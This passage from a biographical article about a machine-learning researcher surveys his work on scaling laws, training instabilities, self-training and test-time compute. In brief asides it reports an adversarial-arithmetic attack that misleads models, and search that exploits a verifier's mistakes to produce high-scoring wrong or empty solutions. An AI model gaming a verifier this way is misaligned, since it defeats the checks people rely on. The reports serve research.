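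In these models, data points and model features play interchangeable roles, so the exponents for parameters and data are the same. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a $d$-dimensional manifold must fall at a rate tied to $1/d$, which gives the geometric result again.

Bahri and colleagues tested the variance-limited predictions by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger image sets, and networks up to 11,585 units wide on about 100 images. The measured exponents were close to the predicted value of 1 across different data sets, architectures and loss functions.

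They first tested the resolution-limited cases on artificial tasks, in which a "student" network learned to imitate a random "teacher" network. This let them set the input dimension $d$, from 2 to 9, and the exponents closely matched $4/d$. On real images, where they had to estimate $d$, they described the relationship as "less clear". This is a serious gap in the evidence, because they thought resolution-limited scaling was closer to how people train networks in practice. Two further experiments support the weaker claim that the exponent depends on the inputs. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot.

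### Rival explanations

Later theorists kept the two types of scaling, but according to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), both can occur in the same regime, depending on which resource grows. When a model has far more data than parameters, adding parameters relieves the bottleneck and gives resolution-limited scaling, while adding data, which is already plentiful, gives variance-limited scaling.

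The explanation based on manifolds has proved more contentious, especially for language. The distance to the nearest training example has an obvious meaning for points on a smooth surface, but not for sentences. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replaced it with the distance over which a model can use earlier text. The strongest correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, while sampling noise in a corpus of $D$ tokens is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can only learn from correlations that stand out from the noise. Setting the two equal gives a usable context of

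$$n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty above its floor falls as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the context length. Substituting $n^*$ gives a data exponent of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ without fitting any parameters to the scaling curve. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma\approx0.325$, so doubling the usable context removes about a fifth of the excess loss. Their predictions agreed well with the curves of Transformers they trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles.

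This is stronger evidence about language than the 2021 paper had, though it comes from fairly small corpora. It also depends on the network quickly learning whatever lies within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods to fail at that. They consider theories with fixed features of limited use for language models, which is another form of the objection about features raised in the infinite-width debate.

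In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. The excess loss followed a power law, with average exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size, even though neither the walks nor the connections contained one. Counting how often one point follows another would make the excess loss fall as $1/D$, which they identify with the variance-limited case. They also warn that leaving the floor $L_\infty$ out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its real size, so published exponents are not always comparable.

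The two results are compatible, because power laws in text may well determine the exponent for language even if other data can produce scaling without them. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of text, deriving the scaling law from word frequencies through vocabulary growth and entropy.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead explains scaling by how a model represents features internally. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so the interference between features and the resulting loss also fall as $1/m$. Four families of openly available language models fitted this prediction. Bahri and colleagues had also derived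 a loss that falls in inverse proportion to width, but from random variation between networks trained on little data, so measuring an exponent of 1 is not enough to identify its cause.

Researchers have not settled whether the exponent depends on the training algorithm. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared five algorithms on a simple kernel-like model and found that those which rescale the gradient in different directions gave larger exponents. They left open whether this carries over to large language models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) instead fits one set of exponents to all algorithms and gives each algorithm only two factors, which rescale the effective model size and amount of data. If that is right, a better algorithm works like a fixed multiplier on model size and data, whereas its advantage grows with scale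 if Ramani and Jain's result carries over.

### Reproducing large failures in small models

Teams building large Transformers had reported training runs that failed even though the same settings had worked on smaller models, and few researchers could afford to repeat such runs. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that raising the learning rate could produce two of these failures in small models. The researchers trained each model at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured the average gap between the final loss and the best one. Lee, Justin Gilmer and Simon Kornblith, the last three of the paper's 16 authors, contributed equally.

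One failure occurs in self-attention. For each pair of positions in a text, the network multiplies a "query" by a "key" to get a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 10 and 0 give the first position 99.995% of the weight. When scores grow very large, each position attends to just one other and training breaks down. The remedy is to normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them, which other researchers had already done in a 22-billion-parameter model. With this change, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

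The other failure affects the scores from which the network calculates its final probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{y_j}.$$

Adding the same number to every score $y_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the scores from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the scores became extremely negative late in training. Adding a small penalty on $(\log Z)^2$, which also came from work on earlier large models, fixed the problem.

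Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure before it happened. In their runs without normalisation, every model whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted value. This was a single prediction about a known problem, and the work covers slow breakdowns rather than the sudden jumps in loss that also affect large runs.

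Other trends revealed a less familiar problem. Adam, the usual training algorithm for Transformers, divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$. This constant, normally $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow. Once a gradient is about $10^{-8}$, the constant halves the step, and smaller gradients barely move the parameters. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved a model with 4.8 billion parameters trained at a very high learning rate.

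### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying dozens of learning rates on the largest models is too expensive, so engineers prefer to find good settings on a small model and reuse them. This requires a parameterization, a set of rules for changing the initial weights and learning rates with width. Greg Yang and others had presented the maximal update parameterization, or muP, as the only one that allows settings to transfer across widths. In the 2023 experiments, muP kept the best learning rate stable but did not lower the loss.

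*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which Lee also co-wrote, examined an assumption behind muP. A unit in a layer of width $n$ adds up $n$ products. The sum is about $\sqrt n$ times the size of one product if their signs are random, and about $n$ times if their signs are all the same. At a width of 10,000, those multiples are 100 and 10,000, and the learning rate has to compensate for the difference. The theory of muP assumes that updates become strongly aligned in particular places, making the products there tend to have the same sign. Everett and colleagues found that alignment in trained networks was mostly intermediate and changed a great deal during training.

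They then trained tens of thousands of language models, using four parameterizations, three types of training algorithm and 14 widths, from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. All four parameterizations allowed settings to transfer, provided each type of layer had its own learning rate. The standard parameterization also beat muP. These are the losses of the largest models trained with Adam:

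| Learning rates | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.727 |
| Separate rules for each type of layer | 2.576 | 2.646 |
| Separate rules, with constants tuned on a smaller model | 2.572 | 2.599 |

muP may have looked better before because earlier researchers gave it separate, tuned rates but gave the standard version a single rate. In this table, the same comparison would be 2.599 against 2.625, and muP would win. When both were treated the same way, a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat a muP model with 26.8 billion.

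Under muP's assumptions, networks with the standard parameterization can't learn features in the infinite-width limit, whatever their learning rates, but they can under the weaker assumptions of Everett and colleagues.

To address the problem with $\epsilon$, they also proposed a version of Adam that replaces the division with an arctangent function and needs no $\epsilon$. It helped two of the parameterizations but made no difference to standard or muP models at the sizes they tested. The 2023 improvement had come with an unusually high learning rate and a larger starting $\epsilon$, which may explain the discrepancy.

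The main experiments varied only the width and gave every model the same number of training steps, whereas developers normally train larger models on more data. Additional runs that trained larger models for longer suggested that learning rates should then fall more steeply with width. The ranking of parameterizations is also unsettled. In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues reported preliminary evidence from much smaller Transformers that models trained with muP may make better use of their parameters than those trained with the standard parameterization.

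## Language models at Google DeepMind and the move to Anthropic

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and Lee became a researcher at Google DeepMind. He worked on the Gemini team, which builds Google's main language models, and the Path to AGI (PAGI) team, and was a Staff Research Scientist by the time he left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. On his site, Lee says only that he concentrated on "the science of pretraining". His research on training instabilities and on carrying settings from small models to large ones dates from these years and fits that description.

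Two of the papers on Lee's site have hundreds of authors. One introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, and he lists himself as a core contributor. The other is Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, a model built to handle very long inputs. Neither credit shows which part of the work was his.

His role is clearer in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), where he is the second of seven authors, after Brian Lester. Language models usually read text in tokens of about four characters. If each token held more text, a model could process more text with the same computation. Lester, Lee and their co-authors used a small language model to compress text and trained larger models on the result. With ordinary strong compression, the larger models did no better than chance, apparently because they couldn't learn to follow the compression procedure.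 Restarting the compressor every 16 bits fixed this. For the same computation per byte of text, these models did better than models that read single bytes but worse than models with standard tokens. One likely reason is that the same word often became different tokens. In one example sentence, "elephants" appears three times and is split in three different ways.

Lee also co-wrote *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp et al., 2023) with 29 others. The paper found that deliberately misleading text inserted into simple sums could make leading models answer wrongly, and that further training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

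### Training on checked answers

Training a model to solve problems often requires worked solutions for it to imitate, and good ones take a lot of work to write. Checking an answer can take much less. A computer can compare the result of a maths problem with the known answer, or run a program on test cases. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used such checks to train models on their own solutions. Avi Singh, John Co-Reyes and Rishabh Agarwal led the project. Lee played a small part, and the contributions note lists him among six people who took part in project discussions. Many of the 41 authors were old colleagues of his, including Pennington, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak, Xiao and Dyer.

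In each round, the model generated 32 solutions to every maths problem, or 64 to every programming problem, and an automatic check discarded the wrong ones. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They then trained the original pretrained model on these solutions and used the improved model to generate solutions for the next round. An earlier method had instead continued training the latest model. Starting again from the original gave similar results on the training task but much better results on a related programming test.

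The method is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting a model to it. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the distribution to imitate is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the model writes one correct solution with probability 0.1, another with probability 0.3, and wrong ones the rest of the time. Under $q$ the two correct solutions have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the wrong ones have zero. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. A problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. About 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, yielded at least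 one correct solution.

Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models. On new MATH problems, the largest one reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Training once on three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only a little. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets had just one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems. The researchers suspected that the model learned more easily from solutions that resembled its own writing. Other factors must matter too, because a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own, probably because the largest model had solved more of the problems.

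The gains soon ran out. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. In programming, the second round made the model worse at new problems, even though its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. This overfitting was a greater risk in programming because the training set had only 2,342 problems. The method also needs a reliable way to check solutions. Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, and these became much more common when the researchers experimented with showing the model the correct answer in advance.

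Letting the model try more than once also helped a lot. When the largest model answered each MATH problem 64 times and gave its most frequent answer, it scored 44.0% without the new training, which was higher than the trained model's score with one attempt. With both the training and the voting, it scored 48.8%.

### Spending more computation on an answer

Voting over 64 attempts is a simple use of test-time compute, the computation spent answering a question after training. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues asked how best to use it and whether it could replace some pretraining. Charlie Snell, from UC Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. Lee was the second of four authors, and Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar supervised jointly. The team tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark.

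Their baseline was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ independent answers and a second model, called a verifier, picks the best. They used a version that adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer. Two solutions that end in 12 and score 0.5 and 0.4 would beat one that ends in 15 and scores 0.8.

Searching for a good solution step by step can improve on this, but it requires a verifier that can score partial solutions. To train one, Snell and colleagues had the model complete solutions many times from each step, and taught the verifier to predict how often the completions were correct. They had first tried a public data set of steps labelled by people, but the resulting verifier was easy to exploit, so wrong solutions could score highly.

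The main search method was beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model generates 16 possible first steps and the verifier keeps the best four. The model then generates four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search, a more elaborate method, runs each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. Looking three steps ahead quadruples the computation.

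Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the number of generated answers was small, but its advantage shrank as that number grew towards 256, and it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation. This is probably because a stronger search is also better at finding the verifier's mistakes. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

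Results also depended on how hard the questions were for the model, which Snell and colleagues divided into five levels by how often it answered correctly. On the two easiest levels, larger budgets made beam search less accurate. They suggest that the verifier probably scores most answers to easy questions correctly, so more searching only amplifies any misleading patterns it has learned. On the next two levels, where the model seldom found the right approach unaided, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method helped much.

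The other way to improve on best-of-N is to have the model revise its answers. Asking a model to correct itself had mostly failed on reasoning problems, so Snell and colleagues trained one to do it. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to repair mistakes instead of starting again. Its accuracy kept improving over chains of revisions much longer than those it had trained on. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Because the last answer in a chain was not always the best, they used the verifier or a majority vote to choose from the whole chain.

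Overall, a chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent answers. On easy questions, putting every attempt into one chain worked best, probably because the first attempt was usually close. Hard questions needed a mixture of revisions and independent answers.

These results suggest choosing the method separately for each question. Snell and colleagues define the "compute-optimal" strategy for a question $q$ and a budget $N$ as the settings $\theta$ that give the best chance of a correct answer:

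$$\theta^*_q(N)=\arg\max_\theta\;\Pr(\text{correct answer to } q\mid\theta,N).$$

They chose the best settings for each difficulty level on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. With revisions, this strategy beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256. With search, 16 answers did nearly as well as 64.

The fourfold saving does not count the compute needed to estimate how hard each question is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers to each question, eight times the largest search budget. They also tried using the verifier's scores instead of the correct answers, which worked nearly as well on small budgets but needed the same 2,048 samples. They acknowledged the omission and suggested training a model to predict difficulty directly. Until a method like that works with little compute,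 the fourfold saving remains a potential one.

### Test-time compute or a larger model

They then compared the small model, with extra computation for each question, to a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answered once. For a fair comparison, total computation has to be equal. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes about $6PD_{\text{train}}$ operations, and generating $D_{\text{answer}}$ tokens takes about $2PD_{\text{answer}}$. If the small model may use $k$ times its normal computation on answers, the totals match when

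$$6PD_{\text{train}}+2kPD_{\text{answer}}=14\left(6PD_{\text{train}}+2PD_{\text{answer}}\right).$$

If $R$ is the ratio $D_{\text{answer}}/D_{\text{train}}$, then $k=14+39/R$. A developer who expects a model to generate far fewer tokens than it was trained on can therefore use a lot of extra computation on each answer. Snell and colleagues tested three values of $R$.

| $R$ | Computation per answer, relative to a single attempt |
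|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, especially when $R$ was low. The larger model was usually the better choice for the hardest questions, and for all but the easy ones when $R$ was high. Extra attempts help when a model already has a reasonable chance of success, but they can't make up for knowledge or ability that it lacks.

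The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The researchers used the correct answers to sort the questions by difficulty, which a developer couldn't do in real use. They also assumed that the larger model would train on the same amount of data as the small one, although increasing both data and parameters might have used the computation better. But they never combined step-by-step search with revisions, so better test-time methods might have improved the small model's results.

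### What reasoning models have shown since

Snell and colleagues expected later models to learn to check and revise their work without special training for each task. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have largely confirmed this. They are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they often detect and correct mistakes in that reasoning. Using extra compute at test time is now normal for language models.

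Later experiments also supported the case for small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the same 500 MATH questions after the researchers chose the best test-time strategy for it. A model with seven billion parameters beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those questions and on a harder competition. These differences in size are larger than the factor of 14 in the 2024 comparison, but the models came from different developers and differed in more than size, so the results can't show how much pretraining test-time compute can replace.

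The best strategy still depends on the model and the question. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known strategies on eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that none was best in every case. Reasoning models fell into two groups that differed in how the quality of their reasoning varied with its length and the difficulty of the problem. For each type of model, though, the best achievable performance kept rising with the compute budget.

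Choosing a strategy for each question without using much computation was still a research problem in 2026. *SETS* (2025) defines compute-optimal scaling much as Snell and colleagues do, but chooses settings for a whole data set, so it does not need to estimate the difficulty of each question. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a way to divide computation between questions.

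### Anthropic

Lee joined Anthropic in June 2024 as a Member of Technical Staff, the company's general title for researchers and engineers. He describes his work there only as research in machine learning and artificial intelligence. His site still listed him in that position in September 2025, and there is no sign of a later one.

Several of his papers came out after the move, but they don't show what he does at Anthropic. The test-time compute paper appeared in August 2024, still listing his affiliation as Google DeepMind, and again in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to dblp, he also co-wrote a paper in August 2024 on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Jiri Hron was its first author, and most of the others were Lee's colleagues from Google. Apart from the ICLR paper, no paper or model credit from 2025 or 2026 is certainly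 his.

Some directories are out of date. dblp still listed him at Google Brain in 2025, and LLMpeople, a directory of language-model researchers, listed him at Google DeepMind in March 2026. LLMpeople also credits him with work on Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. The credit could be for work he did before leaving, or it could belong to someone else with the same name.

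Lee has no known talks, interviews or posts about the pace of AI progress, safety or governance. The closest he has come is a passage in the test-time compute paper, where he and his three co-authors suggest, as a direction for research, training a model on the results of its own extra computation in an "iterative self-improvement loop". They don't discuss whether this would be safe.
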